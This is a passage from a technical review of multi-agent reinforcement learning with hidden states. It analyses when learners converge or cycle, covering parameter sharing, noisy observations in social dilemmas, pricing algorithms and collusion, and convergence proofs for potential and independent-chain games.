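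A single agent could in principle avoid shifting beliefs by remembering what it has seen and done. Garrido-Merchán explains that this history contains everything available to the agent about the hidden state, so a belief calculated from it can take the place of the state. With several agents, an agent needs a joint belief about the state and the other agents' histories, because their future actions depend on those histories. The others also need beliefs about its history, which leads to an infinite hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs.

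### Learning how often signals occur

Agents could avoid this hierarchy by tracking only how often each signal occurs. *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling* (Hamed, Marden and Shamma, 2026) examines when such agents settle. In the games it studies, the environment has a hidden state w, and each agent receives signals s that depend on w. The agent knows its own local state x, such as a firm's inventory, and keeps a memory z, such as its last signal. It builds a model μ(z, x) that gives the probability of each signal for each combination of memory and local state. When it plans, it treats this model as fixed. It accounts for the effect of its actions on its local state but assumes that they do not affect the signals.

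An empirical evidence equilibrium, a concept that Dudebout and Shamma introduced in 2012, is a set of policies and models that meets two conditions:

- optimality: each agent's policy is the best one according to its own model;
- consistency: each model matches the long-run signal frequencies that occur when everyone follows these policies.

An agent in such an equilibrium may be quite wrong about what produces its signals, but the frequencies it observes never contradict its model.

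Learning proceeds in rounds of three steps:

1. Each agent adopts the policy of always taking its highest-rated action.
2. All agents keep these policies until the long-run signal frequencies are known exactly, and each agent takes its own frequencies as its new model.
3. Each agent recalculates its ratings once, using

Q_new(z, x, a) = Σ_s μ(z, x)[s] {g(x, a, s) + γ E[V(z′, x′)]}.

Here g is the reward, z′ and x′ are the next memory and local state, and V is the highest current rating at z′ and x′. The second step is equivalent to using an infinite batch.

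If no action affected the environment or the local states, the frequencies would be the same in every round and the ratings would converge, as in the standard proof for Q-learning. Once actions matter, each change of policy changes the data behind the next one. Hamed and colleagues measure the strength of this effect by the coupling value

λ = ε_Φ + N ε_φ,

where N is the number of agents. To find ε_Φ, they compare the environment's transition probabilities under each joint action with a baseline that ignores actions. For each state they add up the absolute differences over all next states, and ε_Φ bounds the largest such sum. The term ε_φ does the same for the agents' local states.

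Their theorem for greedy agents states that the ratings, models and policies converge to an equilibrium if λ is small enough. It requires that:

- the environment and the agents together have a unique long-run distribution under any policies;
- the long-run distribution changes by at most a constant κ times any change in the transition probabilities;
- every combination of memory and local state occurs with at least some minimum frequency;
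- an equilibrium exists in which each agent's best action is better than the alternatives by a positive margin.

The proof bounds how far a policy change can move the models, and how far the models can then move the ratings. Both bounds are proportional to λ. If the ratings are within half the margin of their equilibrium values, every agent picks its equilibrium action. The policies then stop changing, and the remaining error in the ratings shrinks by a factor of γ per round.

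A second theorem covers softmax agents and does not assume that an equilibrium with a margin exists. For small enough λ, each round brings any two tables of ratings closer together, so all starting tables lead to the same result. That result is only an approximate equilibrium, because a softmax agent sometimes takes an inferior action.

Geng and colleagues' stability result holds for any coupling strength, but only if the learners start close enough to the policy in question. It also requires every prescribed action to be strictly best. Hamed and colleagues' theorems cover distant starting points too, but require weak coupling.

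### Why the second agent cycles

Hamed and colleagues illustrate the theorems with an example that has two agents and four hidden states. Each agent has two actions, two signals and two local states, and remembers its last signal. The discount factor is 0.7. The transition probabilities are a mix of baseline probabilities that ignore the agents' actions and probabilities that depend on them. The weight α on the action-dependent part is the strength of the coupling, not a learning rate. With both greedy and softmax action choice, the policies converged at α = 0.9, but agent 2's policy cycled at α = 1.

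The published tables contain enough detail to work out why. Agent 1 earns more from action 2 whichever signal arrives, so it chooses that action and stops changing. Agent 2's rewards are less clear-cut:

| Agent 2's action | Reward with signal 1 | Reward with signal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | −100 |
| 2 | −21 | −37 |

Action 1 is better if the chance of signal 1 is above 63/115, or 54.8%. When the last signal was 1, the chance is always high enough. When the last signal was 2, it depends on agent 2's own policy. At α = 1, the calculation gives:

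| Agent 2's policy | Chance of signal 1 after signal 2 | Better action after signal 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 53.1% | 2 | −21.5 |
| The action with the same number as the last signal | 57.9% | 1 | −19.2 |

Each policy produces signal frequencies that make the other one look better, so agent 2 switches in every round. Its remaining two deterministic policies are not stable either, which means that no equilibrium of the kind assumed in the greedy theorem exists at α = 1. At α = 0.9 it barely exists. With "always action 1", the chance of signal 1 after signal 2 is then 54.81%, against a threshold of 54.78%, so even a slightly stronger coupling would start the cycle. (The paper prints two matrices with the same label. Reading the first as the baseline reproduces the published frequencies.)

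The game has two agents, but only agent 2 is still learning when the cycle occurs, so freezing agent 1's policy would change nothing. Agent 2 disturbs its own implied belief, much as the blind agent does in the two-state task.

Hamed and colleagues did not run the example with the state visible, but one can infer the result from the tables. The probability of each signal in a given state does not depend on the agents' policies. Agent 1 would still choose action 2 in every state, so agent 2 would face an ordinary single-agent problem, where this kind of value iteration converges. The cycle therefore requires the hidden state but not a second learner.

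The paper's figures show the policies but not the rewards, and the rewards suggest that the cycle is far from catastrophic. Agent 2's average reward over the two policies is about −20.4, only about 1 point per step less than it would earn by keeping the better one. Always choosing action 2 would earn −26.4.

The softmax runs use a temperature of 1 (the inverse of the intensity of choice β), which allows little exploration when rewards are as large as 100, so they do not show that exploration fails to help. The shift from 53.1% to 57.9% changes the difference between agent 2's ratings by about 5.5, enough to raise its chance of taking action 1 after signal 2 from 13% to 97%. Interpolating between these two points suggests that agent 2 would settle at a temperature of 2. It would probably also settle at a temperature of 1 if each round moved the old ratings only halfway to the new ones instead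 of replacing them.

The runs are also far outside the range the theorems cover. In the example, λ is about 2.8 at α = 0.9 and 3.2 at α = 1. With these rewards and a temperature of 1, the proof for softmax agents works only if κλ is below about 0.0000007. For the run that converged, κ would have to be below about 0.0000002, but agent 2's policy alone changes a signal's probability by several percentage points. Hamed and colleagues report that they commonly see convergence well beyond the proven range. Their theorems establish convergence when coupling is sufficiently weak, but give no useful estimate of how strong it can become before convergence fails.

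### Two copies of one policy

Agents can also lack information about themselves. Developers often train one policy and run a copy of it in every agent. This practice, called parameter sharing, reduces the experience needed for training. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) shows how it can fail in the XOR game, where two agents succeed only if they choose different actions. If both copies choose Left with probability p, they succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Two agents with separate policies can succeed every time.

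Fu and colleagues' result bounds how well a shared policy can do, but doesn't show whether learning would reach that bound. For two softmax Q-learners, the deterministic learning equations show that it can fail to. Suppose that two copies of a policy each receive 1 when their actions differ and −1 when they match, and that neither can tell which copy it is. If each chooses Left with probability p, Left earns 1 − 2p on average and Right earns 2p − 1. These are the blind agent's rewards in the two-state task, so the shared policy follows the same update and has the same stability limit. At α = 0.01 and β′ = 400, it also enters the same cycle, in which the copies usually choose the same action and earn close to the worst reward.

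This version avoids the doubt about the +1 rewards missing from the two-state task, because the two copies change policies together and earn nothing extra by switching. The policies in the cycle average a reward of −0.92 per step, whether the copies keep each policy for two steps or a million. Sampling noise could still disturb the updates.

Agents that train separate policies usually escape. Let x and y be their log odds of choosing Left. Each agent now responds to the other's policy:

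x_new = (1 − α)x − 2αβ′ tanh(y/2)

y_new = (1 − α)y − 2αβ′ tanh(x/2).

Near the even mix, each update multiplies the sum x + y by 1 − α − αβ′, as with the shared policy, but it multiplies the difference x − y by 1 − α + αβ′. Any small difference grows if β′ is above 1. At β′ = 400 it grows by a factor of 4.99 per update, while the sum swings back and forth with a factor of −3.01. The chances of choosing Left develop as follows:

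| Updates | Shared policy | Separate agent 1 | Separate agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 1 | 47% | 51% | 46% |
| 2 | 59% | 66% | 42% |
| 3 | 25% | 87% | 5% |
| 4 | 95% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

After four updates the separate agents almost always choose different actions, and their average reward is close to 1.

The escape can fail if the intensity of choice is very high and the agents start almost identical. The difference between their policies grows more slowly once both are nearly deterministic. On the cycle at β′ = 400 it still grows by about 32% per update, but at α = 0.01 it shrinks once β′ exceeds about 804. At β′ = 1000, two agents that start at 51.00% and 51.01% stay synchronized and earn close to −1, even though each has its own policy and no state is hidden. These results come from exact equations, whereas two real learners would collect different random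 samples, which could separate them.

A shared policy could also tell the copies apart if each received a label. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) recommends adding a unique identifier to each agent's observation for this purpose. With a table of ratings, the labelled copies use different rows, and the equations become those of the two separate agents. At β′ = 400, adding the label therefore changes the outcome from the worst to nearly the best.

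Experiments with neural networks confirm that an unlabelled shared policy does poorly, but the published results suggest that it settles on the even mix rather than the cycle. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, trained shared policies on the XOR game. All the deterministic designs levelled off near 50% success, which corresponds to an average reward of 0 on the scale above. Success rose to 100% when each agent drew a random number at every step and saw the other's number, which let the copies take different roles. The policies were trained with PPO, which limits how far the policy moves in one update. This makes overshooting less likely, as do Williams and Singh's small increments in the two-state task.

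### A shared network in a large population

Parameter sharing can also lead to a poor result without any sign of a cycle. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid, where each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 and mutual defection 0. A lone defector received 1 + D and its partner −D, where the harshness D ranged from 0.10 to 0.40. All agents shared one deep Q-network, and each observed only its own last action and those of its neighbours, five bits in total.

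The agents trained for 95,000 steps, with softmax exploration that gradually declined. Weng and Lee then switched learning off and measured cooperation over 5,000 steps at a temperature of 0.10. They repeated every setting with 30 random seeds. Cooperation fell steadily as they increased either D or the exploration during training. With D fixed at 0.25, stronger exploration also reduced the difference between the ratings of cooperation and defection almost to zero. The ratings stayed bounded throughout, and Weng and Lee conclude that learning converges reliably to policies with little cooperation.

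This failure differs from the one in the XOR calculation, where more exploration prevents the cycle. The results also don't directly prove that the policies had stopped changing. Each measurement was a snapshot taken with learning switched off, and averaging over 30 seeds could hide a cycle if the runs were at different stages. However, cooperation and the rating differences declined smoothly and showed no sign of such a cycle.

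Weng and Lee attribute part of the failure to partial observability. Four cooperating neighbours may be a sign of stable cooperation early in training but an accident of exploration later, and the five bits do not distinguish the two cases. To test this, they added information to the observation while leaving the game and the learning algorithm unchanged:

| Added information | Effect on cooperation |
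|---|---|
| Current exploration temperature | modest gains at low to medium exploration, below the original at high exploration |
| Progress of training | large gains in a narrow middle range, then a sharp decline |
| Both | stable, and rising slightly as exploration increased |

The test supports the idea that an observation's meaning can change as the other agents' policies change. Both additions are constant during the final measurement, so they must have had their effect during training, presumably by letting the network keep different estimates for different stages. But they describe the learning process and reveal no more of the environment's state, such as what agents farther away are doing. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what agents would gain from seeing more of the grid.

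It is also unclear how much old experience contributes to the problem. The shared memory holds 90,000 experiences, and 900 agents fill it in 100 steps, so the network never trains on a mixture of early and late stages. Larger memories, which reach further back, led to more cooperation at low exploration.

Weng and Lee also split the population into ten random groups of 90, each with its own network. With these groups, the level of D at which cooperation collapsed partly recovered at high exploration, whereas with a single network it kept falling. But they defined collapse as cooperation below 55% for the single network and below 15% for the groups, because the groups cooperated much less to begin with. Sharing each network among fewer agents changed how they responded to exploration without making them more cooperative overall.

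According to an appendix, cooperation also declines when the agents act greedily after training, which would rule out random actions during the measurement as the cause. But that test used a temperature of 1, ten times as high as in the main experiments. At that temperature, an action rated 0.1 higher than the alternative has only a 52% chance of being chosen, so the test does not show how a greedy population would behave.

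## When does seeing less stabilise learning or improve its result?

Barfuss and Mann (2022) found that in three of their five tests, agents with a poorer view of the state could learn more steadily, faster or with a better result than agents that saw it fully. The reasons for the benefit, and the conditions under which it disappears, differ from test to test.

### A penalty game with hidden roles

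The steadying effect appeared in the penalty game, the two-state version of matching pennies with a keeper and a kicker. The keeper wins if both choose the same side. In this version the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, and agent 1 becomes the kicker after going left and the keeper after going right.

Barfuss and Mann set α = 0.005, β′ = 200 and γ = 0.9, and varied how well the agents could tell the two roles apart:

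| Observation | Policies | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| perfect (ν = 0) | chaos, periodic orbits or limit cycles | swing around 0 |
| noisy (ν = 0.25) | still unstable | swing less |
| both states look the same | agent 1 soon mixes evenly, agent 2 drifts slowly towards an even mix | soon steady at 0 |

The instability under perfect observation is expected, because in ordinary matching pennies at this learning rate the policies settle only if β′ is below about 20.

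Hiding the roles removes each agent's reason to chase the other's strategy. Suppose agent 2 goes left 80% of the time. By going left, agent 1 would earn 0.6 on average as keeper and lose 0.6 as kicker. If it spends half its time in each role and can't tell them apart, these payoffs cancel, and agent 1 can't gain by exploiting agent 2's preference for left.

The learning equations show how the pair gets to that point. Let p and q be the chances that agents 1 and 2 go left. The average advantage of left over right is then

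agent 1: −2(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

agent 2: 2(2p − 1)².

Agent 2's advantage is never negative. If agent 1 favours left, it is usually the kicker, so agent 2 is usually the keeper and does best by matching. If agent 1 favours right, agent 2 is usually the kicker and does best by going the opposite way, which is also left. Agent 2 therefore moves towards left until agent 1 is even. Once agent 2 favours left, agent 1's advantage has the opposite sign to its current preference, which returns agent 1 to an even mix. After that, only the gradual forgetting in the learning rule acts on agent 2. This forgetting is so slow that the published runs did not reach the centre within 1,000 updates, although the rewards were at 0 long before then.

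### A dilemma that noise can resolve

In the second test, less information changed the outcome itself. At each step two agents face either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, with equal probability whatever they did before. Barfuss and Mann list the payoffs in their workshop version:

| Own action | Partner's action | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 5 | 5 |
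| cooperate | defect | −1 | −1 |
| defect | cooperate | 6 | 2 |
| defect | defect | 0 | 0 |

Defecting is always better in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while cooperating is better in the Stag Hunt if the partner is likely enough to cooperate too. Agents that see which game they are in learn to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and usually learn to cooperate in the Stag Hunt, earning an average of 2.5. From some starting policies, they learn to defect in both games and earn 0.

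Now let each agent misread the game with probability ν. Against a partner that always cooperates, an agent that reads "Prisoner's Dilemma" gains 1 by defecting if the reading is right and loses 3 if it is wrong. On average it gains

(1 − ν) × 1 − ν × 3 = 1 − 4ν,

which is negative once ν exceeds 0.25. After reading "Stag Hunt", cooperating is better still. Above that noise level, two agents that always cooperate have no reason to change, and each earns 5.

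This outcome is harder to reach than to maintain. If the partner follows its own readings instead, it sometimes defects in the Stag Hunt by mistake, and the gain from defecting after a "Prisoner's Dilemma" reading becomes (1 − 2ν)², which is positive at every noise level ν below 0.5. Agents that follow their readings could therefore remain stuck, with an average reward of 2.5 − 2ν(1 − ν), which falls towards 2 as ν approaches 0.5.

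Exploration frees them. Barfuss and Mann used β′ = 50, and at that intensity the fixed points of the equations work out as follows:

| Joint policy | Noise levels at which it is stable | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| always defect | all | about 0 |
| follow the reading | below about 0.355 | 2.5 falling to about 2 |
| always cooperate | above about 0.27 | about 5 |

In the simulations, too, the reward first declined as noise increased. Outcomes near 0, 2 and 5 then all occurred over a small range of noise levels, and above that range only those near 0 and 5 remained. With a higher intensity of choice, the middle policy would disappear at a noise level closer to 0.5, so agents that explore less would need more noise to escape it. Noise never removes the worst outcome, because an agent that cooperates with a partner that always defects loses 1 in either game.

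### When only one agent is badly informed

The benefit depends on both agents being uncertain. Barfuss and Mann also ran the test with noise in agent 2's readings only. Agent 1 then always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperates in the Stag Hunt if agent 2 is likely to do so. Agent 2's gain from defecting after reading "Prisoner's Dilemma" is again 1 − 4ν, so agent 2 still switches to full cooperation at about ν = 0.25.

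| Noise in agent 2's readings | Agent 1's average reward | Agent 2's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| just below the change | 2.5 | about 2 |
| well above the change | 5.5 | 2 |

These rewards follow from the payoffs and match the pattern in the simulations, where the well-informed agent ended with a reward above 5. That agent exploits its partner, which cooperates because it can't tell when cooperation is safe. Shared ignorance is fragile because two uninformed agents earn 5 each, but either could raise its own reward to 5.5 by acquiring a good sensor, which would lower the other's reward by 3. Barfuss and Mann conclude that competing individuals are unlikely to evolve this kind of uncertainty, so it may need outside regulation, such as an authority that controls the flow of information.

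*Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2024) reports a similar contrast for two Q-learners in a social dilemma. When they had different information, one continually exploited the other and cooperation collapsed. When they had the same information, a betrayal by either agent restored cooperation by putting both in a state where they tended to cooperate.

### Why learning slows near the change

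In both versions of the dilemma, learning took longest near the noise level at which the outcome changed. Barfuss and Mann call this critical slowing down, a term for the slow recovery of a system close to losing its stable state.

When both agents are uncertain, the cause is feedback between them. If one cooperates a little more after reading "Prisoner's Dilemma", cooperation becomes more attractive to the other, which follows by some fraction f of the change. Each update then multiplies a shared deviation from the fixed point by

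1 − α(1 − f).

Without noise, f is almost 0, and at α = 0.01 the deviation halves in 69 updates. At ν = 0.355, f is about 0.82 for agents that follow their readings, and halving the deviation takes about 390 updates. When f reaches 1, the deviation no longer shrinks, and the agents' reward jumps from about 2 to 5.

The one-sided case has no such loop, because agent 1 defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2's policy therefore changes smoothly, within a narrow band of noise levels around ν = 0.25. The equations still predict that learning takes longer to settle, from about 25 updates without noise to more than 500 at ν = 0.25, but for a different reason. A run counts as settled only once the action probabilities stop changing. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely respond to further learning, while those near 0.5 keep changing slightly for hundreds of updates.

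They also found slow learning next to high-reward settings in a navigation task, though only when the agent had a short memory. They suggest that developers could look for slow learning when searching for good settings. But slow learning does not indicate which agents would benefit. In the one-sided dilemma, the change beyond the slow region more than doubles agent 1's reward and leaves agent 2's reward at its lowest.

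### Coarser views of a renewable resource

A single learner can also benefit slightly from a simplified view. In Barfuss and Mann's harvesting task, an agent takes nothing, a little or a lot from a stock that regrows, such as fish. Taking a lot gives a larger immediate reward, but a depleted stock yields only 10% of the usual reward. Barfuss and Mann divided the stock into six to nine levels and tried every way of merging neighbouring levels into one observation, running each one 100 times.

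Most of the coarser views sped up learning by around 10%, and most lowered the final reward. A few views of intermediate detail raised the reward by around 1%. Learning was fastest with views that merged the two lowest levels but kept the second and third apart, so which levels the agent could distinguish mattered, as well as how many.

The gain appears to contradict a theorem by David Blackwell, which implies that a rational decision maker can't do better with a less accurate view, since it could always ignore the extra detail. But the theorem concerns the best possible use of information, which a learner with fixed settings may not find. The agent also learned with γ = 0.9, which favours early rewards, while the comparison used the average reward per step. With seven to nine levels, the policy with the best average earned 1.3% to 2.4% more than the fully informed learner, so there was room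 for improvement. The successful coarse views made the agent act as if it were more patient. Barfuss and Mann found no regular pattern in which views did this, so a designer would have to find them by trial and error.

### When the players' actions change the state

In the uncertain dilemma, the agents had no influence on which game came next. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) studies pairs of players whose choices do affect the next game. There are two states, both Prisoner's Dilemmas in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner a benefit of 1.8 in the good state or 1.3 in the poor one. Players base their choices on the previous round, and a population of 100 evolves as players imitate strategies that earn more.

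In one game, any defection leads to a single round in the poor state. Without information about the state, the main cooperative strategy is "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both players did the same thing last time and otherwise defects. A player who defects against it earns 1.8, then 0 while both defect, before cooperation resumes. Cooperating in both rounds would have earned only 1.6, so cooperation fails. Players who see the state can make the punishment last longer. Under the strategy that evolved, a defector earns 2.1 over four rounds (1.8, 0, 0 and 0.3), compared with 3.2 from cooperating throughout.

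A small change to the game makes information about the state reduce cooperation instead of increasing it. If the players can leave the poor state only when at least one of them cooperates there, win-stay, lose-shift makes defection unprofitable. Defecting earns 1.8, 0 and 0.3, a total of 2.1, compared with 2.4 for cooperating. Players don't need to see the state for this to work, and populations that couldn't see it cooperated most. With information, close variants of the strategy could spread by chance, and some of these allowed defectors to invade.

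Kleshnina and colleagues found that information usually increased cooperation in the games they compared. Their populations evolve by imitation, so we can't use the results to predict what Q-learners would do, but they suggest that benefits from ignorance are the exception.

### What pricing algorithms observe

Whoever sets up a pricing algorithm decides what it observes. In *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, Possnig (2024) analysed two firms whose actor–critic Q-learners repeatedly choose how much to produce. Higher total output tends to lower the price. Under standard assumptions, learners that observe nothing reach the Nash equilibrium of a single round, which is the competitive benchmark.

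Possnig then lets both firms observe a variable with two values, A and B. Let P_AB be the probability of moving from A to B, P_BA the reverse, and P′ the change in each as a firm produces more. The learners cannot settle on the competitive outcome if

|b + γ (P′_AB + P′_BA)/ω × u₂/u₁₁| > 1.

Here b, between −1 and 0, measures how a firm's best single-round output responds to its rival's output. The ratio u₂/u₁₁ compares the harm from the rival's output with the curvature of the firm's own profit, and ω = 1 − γ + γ(P_AB + P_BA).

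If the variable records only whether the last price was low or high, the chance of moving to each value is the same from A as from B. The two changes then cancel, leaving |b| < 1, so the competitive outcome is stable. What Possnig calls a direction-switching variable changes value after a low price and stays the same after a high one. The two changes are then equal and add up, which can make the competitive outcome unstable.

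The same variable can support collusion, as Possnig (2023) explains in an earlier version. In A both firms produce little, and in B they produce a lot as a punishment. Overproducing in A makes a low price more likely, which triggers the punishment, and producing too little in B makes a high price more likely, which prolongs it. Under further conditions the learners can settle on this pattern, although the analysis does not rule out that they cycle instead. Here the simpler observation is better for customers and worse for the firms. The newer *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion* applies the approach to price competition and uses it to assess limits on the data that algorithms may use.

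Simulations by Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, show both effects of seeing less. Two Q-learning firms took turns to choose one of seven prices from 0 to 1, with 1,000 runs for each arrangement:

| What the firms observe | Runs ending in price cycles | Runs ending at the monopoly price of 1/2 | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| both see the rival's last price | 29.5% | 25.2% | fixed price of 1/3 |
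| one sees it, the other sees nothing | 0% | 8.4% | fixed price of 1/6 (74.2%) |
| one sees it, the other also sees its own last price | 5% | 51.2% | monopoly price |

Removing one firm's observations ended the cycles and roughly halved the average price. The paper's text claims that prices rose, but its tables show that they fell. The end of the cycles follows partly from the set-up. Once exploration has stopped, a firm that observes nothing can change its price only if its policy changes, so the usual cycle of mutual undercutting is impossible. The steady prices do show that this firm's policy had stopped changing. But giving one firm extra memory also removed most of the cycles, so stability in this market does not require seeing less.

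### When hiding the state becomes harmful

Noise helps in the social dilemma because it blends the payoffs of two games in a favourable proportion. Defecting against a cooperator loses 3 in the Stag Hunt and gains 1 in the other game. If it lost 1 and gained 3 instead, noise above 0.25 would make defecting better after either reading, and the agents would lose the cooperation they could have had in the Stag Hunt. The agents' actions don't affect which game comes next, so a reading is correct with probability 1 − ν under every policy. Learning therefore cannot shift the belief that a reading implies, and the blend stays constant.

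The penalty game lacks that protection, because agent 1's choices determine how often it is in each role. Hiding the roles also pushes agent 2 towards going left. If agent 2 always goes left, agent 1 wins whenever it changes role and loses whenever it doesn't, which is the task in which the blind learner became trapped.

Whether agent 1 falls into the trap depends on the size of its updates. Once agent 2 always goes left, agent 1 overshoots if β′ exceeds 2/α − 1, the blind learner's limit. At α = 0.005 this is 399, about twice the value that Barfuss and Mann used. The table compares their settings with those of the original catastrophic run, using the same equations and starting policies. It gives each agent's chance of going left when the roles are hidden:

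| Updates | Agent 1 (α = 0.005, β′ = 200) | Agent 2 | Agent 1 (α = 0.01, β′ = 400) | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| 1 | 73% | 48% | 81% | 71% |
| 2 | 74% | 59% | 35% | 98% |
| 3 | 70% | 69% | 84% | 99% |
| 4 | 64% | 76% | 2% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 57% | 78% | 98% | over 99.9% |

At the lower setting, agent 1 is back at 50% after about ten updates. At the higher setting, it keeps alternating and earns about −0.92 per step, while agent 2 earns 0.92. If both agents begin at 60%, however, they settle even at the higher setting. As in the original task, the calculation leaves out the win that agent 1 gets each time its policy flips. With that reservation, the game in which hiding the state stabilised learning also contains a cycle that is catastrophic for agent 1.

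## In which games do partially informed learners provably settle?

An agent's implied belief about the hidden state can shift because its own policy or another agent's policy changes. Most convergence proofs for partially informed learners restrict the game to remove one or both of these effects. The weak coupling condition used by Hamed and colleagues limits both. Other proofs rely on memory, separate local states, shared observations or exactly opposed rewards.

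Some proofs guarantee last-iterate convergence, meaning that the policies in use approach an equilibrium. Many guarantee only that the average of past policies does, which can happen even if the learners cycle forever. In the matching-pennies loop, for example, each player's chance of playing heads never settles, but it averages 50%, the equilibrium value.

### Potential games

In a potential game, a single function Φ of the joint policy captures every agent's incentives. If agent i changes its policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′ while the others keep theirs, then

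Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ),

where Vᵢ is agent i's expected total reward and π₋ᵢ stands for the others' policies. Any game in which all agents receive the same reward has a potential, namely that reward.

If agents change their policies one at a time, and only when they gain, every change raises the potential Φ, so they can never return to an earlier joint policy. Matching pennies cannot have a potential, because each of the four switches in its loop raises the switching player's reward by 2, and Φ would have to rise by 8 over the loop yet return to its starting value.

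Agents that change their actions simultaneously can still cycle in a potential game. In the XOR game, two agents succeed only by choosing different actions, so agents that start with the same action and always switch together keep failing.

A potential also doesn't guarantee that an agent will settle if it misjudges its gains. A single agent's own reward is a potential, but the blind agent in the two-state task still cycles because its memoryless estimates show gains from switching that do not exist.

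### Separate states and linked rewards

*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives an algorithm that deals with both problems. Each agent sees only its own noisy observations, actions and rewards, and the agents don't communicate. The game must have decoupled dynamics, meaning that each agent has a local state that only its own actions influence, and its observations depend only on that state. Rewards may depend on everyone's states and actions. At every step, a change in one agent's local state and action must change that agent's reward and a common potential function by the same amount.

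Radio transmitters that share a channel can fit this description. A transmitter's local state might be its battery level, which depends on its own transmissions, while its reward also depends on whether others transmit at the same time. If the local state were instead a queue of unsent packets, and packets that collided stayed in the queue, other transmitters would affect that state and the dynamics would no longer be decoupled.

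An agent's best action could depend on its entire history, so Jordan and Kamgarpour shorten the history to a window of the last m observations and the actions between them. This works if old information fades, a condition called filter stability. Take two different beliefs about the state and update both with the same action and observation. The distance between them must shrink by a factor of 1 − ρ or less, for some positive ρ. If an episode lasts H steps and each reward is between 0 and 1, the window changes the value of a policy by at most

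4H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1).

In the two-state task, the action alone determines the next state, so any two beliefs agree after one step and ρ = 1. A window of two observations includes the last action, so the error is zero. With a window of one observation (m = 1), the policy is memoryless, and the error bound of 4H² exceeds the largest possible total reward. This fits Barfuss and Mann's finding that remembering the last action ended the cycle.

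Learning repeats three steps:

1. All agents keep their policies fixed for a batch of episodes, apart from occasional random actions.
2. Each agent estimates from its own data how windows follow one another and what each action earns.
3. For every window, the agent moves a small fraction of its probability to the action it now rates highest.

Taking only partial steps prevents the full simultaneous switches that cause the XOR cycle. The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, at least one joint policy along the way is an approximate Nash equilibrium, even against deviations that use the full history. It doesn't identify that policy or show that later ones stay close to it. The equilibrium may also be poor. In the XOR game, mixing evenly is an equilibrium, but the agents then succeed only half the time.

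The number of samples and amount of computation required are quasi-polynomial, with an exponent that grows with the logarithm of the required precision. They do not grow exponentially with the number of agents, as they did in earlier results. The guaranteed bounds can still be enormous. For a task of 100 steps with ρ = 0.5, the error bound falls below 0.1 only with a window of 20 observations. An agent with two actions and two possible observations would then have to distinguish about 550 billion windows, and the proof would require more than 10⁶⁶ episodes between updates for an accuracy of 0.1. Far fewer episodes may be enough in practice. In simulations of a transmission game and a cooperative grid world, the algorithm converged, and it approximated the equilibrium more closely with longer windows.

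Several realistic features would break the assumptions. Robots that can block one another's path have coupled dynamics, and zero-sum games generally have no potential function. Filter stability requires states that mix quickly and observations that are noisy enough, and the proof also requires every observation to have some minimum probability in every state. A very precise sensor can violate this minimum, although an agent could add noise to its own readings. The agents' policies must also visit the windows that matter for their best responses often enough. Jordan and Kamgarpour list this requirement as a limitation, because whether it holds depends on the path learning takes.

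### Independent chains with any rewards

*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) does not require a potential function and allows any rewards. Each player again controls its own local state, but now observes it exactly. Players do not know their own state's transition probabilities and cannot observe other players' states or actions.

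The players learn from one continuous run and update after every step, without agreeing on when an episode ends. Each player keeps a target for the share of time it spends in every combination of local state, action and next state. When the others' policies are fixed, its average reward is linear in these shares, which makes them easier to adjust than the policy. After each reward, the player shifts its target slightly towards combinations that earned more, while keeping every state–action pair above a minimum share δ. It revises its estimates of the transition probabilities whenever its count of visits to a pair reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

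The main theorem concerns regret, the difference between what a player earned on average and what the best fixed policy would have earned against the others' actual policies. With high probability, regret after T steps is roughly proportional to 1/√T, so quadrupling the length of a run halves it. The record of play then approximates a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mixture of joint policies from which no player could gain by committing to one fixed policy in advance. No known method efficiently finds a Nash equilibrium in all these games, and there is strong reason to think no such method exists.

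Low regret rules out some cycles but not others. Players in the matching-pennies loop have almost no regret, because each averages about 0 and no fixed policy would earn more against an opponent that averages an even mix. Two synchronised agents in the XOR game earn close to −1 per step, while either could earn about 0 by keeping any fixed policy as the other alternates. Their regret is therefore close to 1 per step, so the theorem rules out this catastrophic cycle for players that use Etesami's algorithm.

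The players' current policies converge only under a further condition, variational stability. This requires the players' combined direction of improvement to point towards a unique equilibrium from any other combination of policies. The updates must also shrink at a suitable rate. Matching pennies is not variationally stable because the combined direction is exactly perpendicular to the direction of the equilibrium. Neither is the XOR game, because it has several equilibria.

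Etesami's applications include households with solar panels and batteries, which affect one another through the price of electricity. The theorem assumes that the players' chains are independent, which would not hold for neighbours under the same clouds. It also assumes that a player keeps visiting all its local states whatever policy it follows. This would fail for a household that could stop using electricity, because its battery would fill and stay full.

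As with the window method, the formal guarantee applies only after many steps. With two local states, two actions, an expected four steps to visit both states and a minimum share of 5%, that means about 170 billion steps.

### Informative observations and shared information

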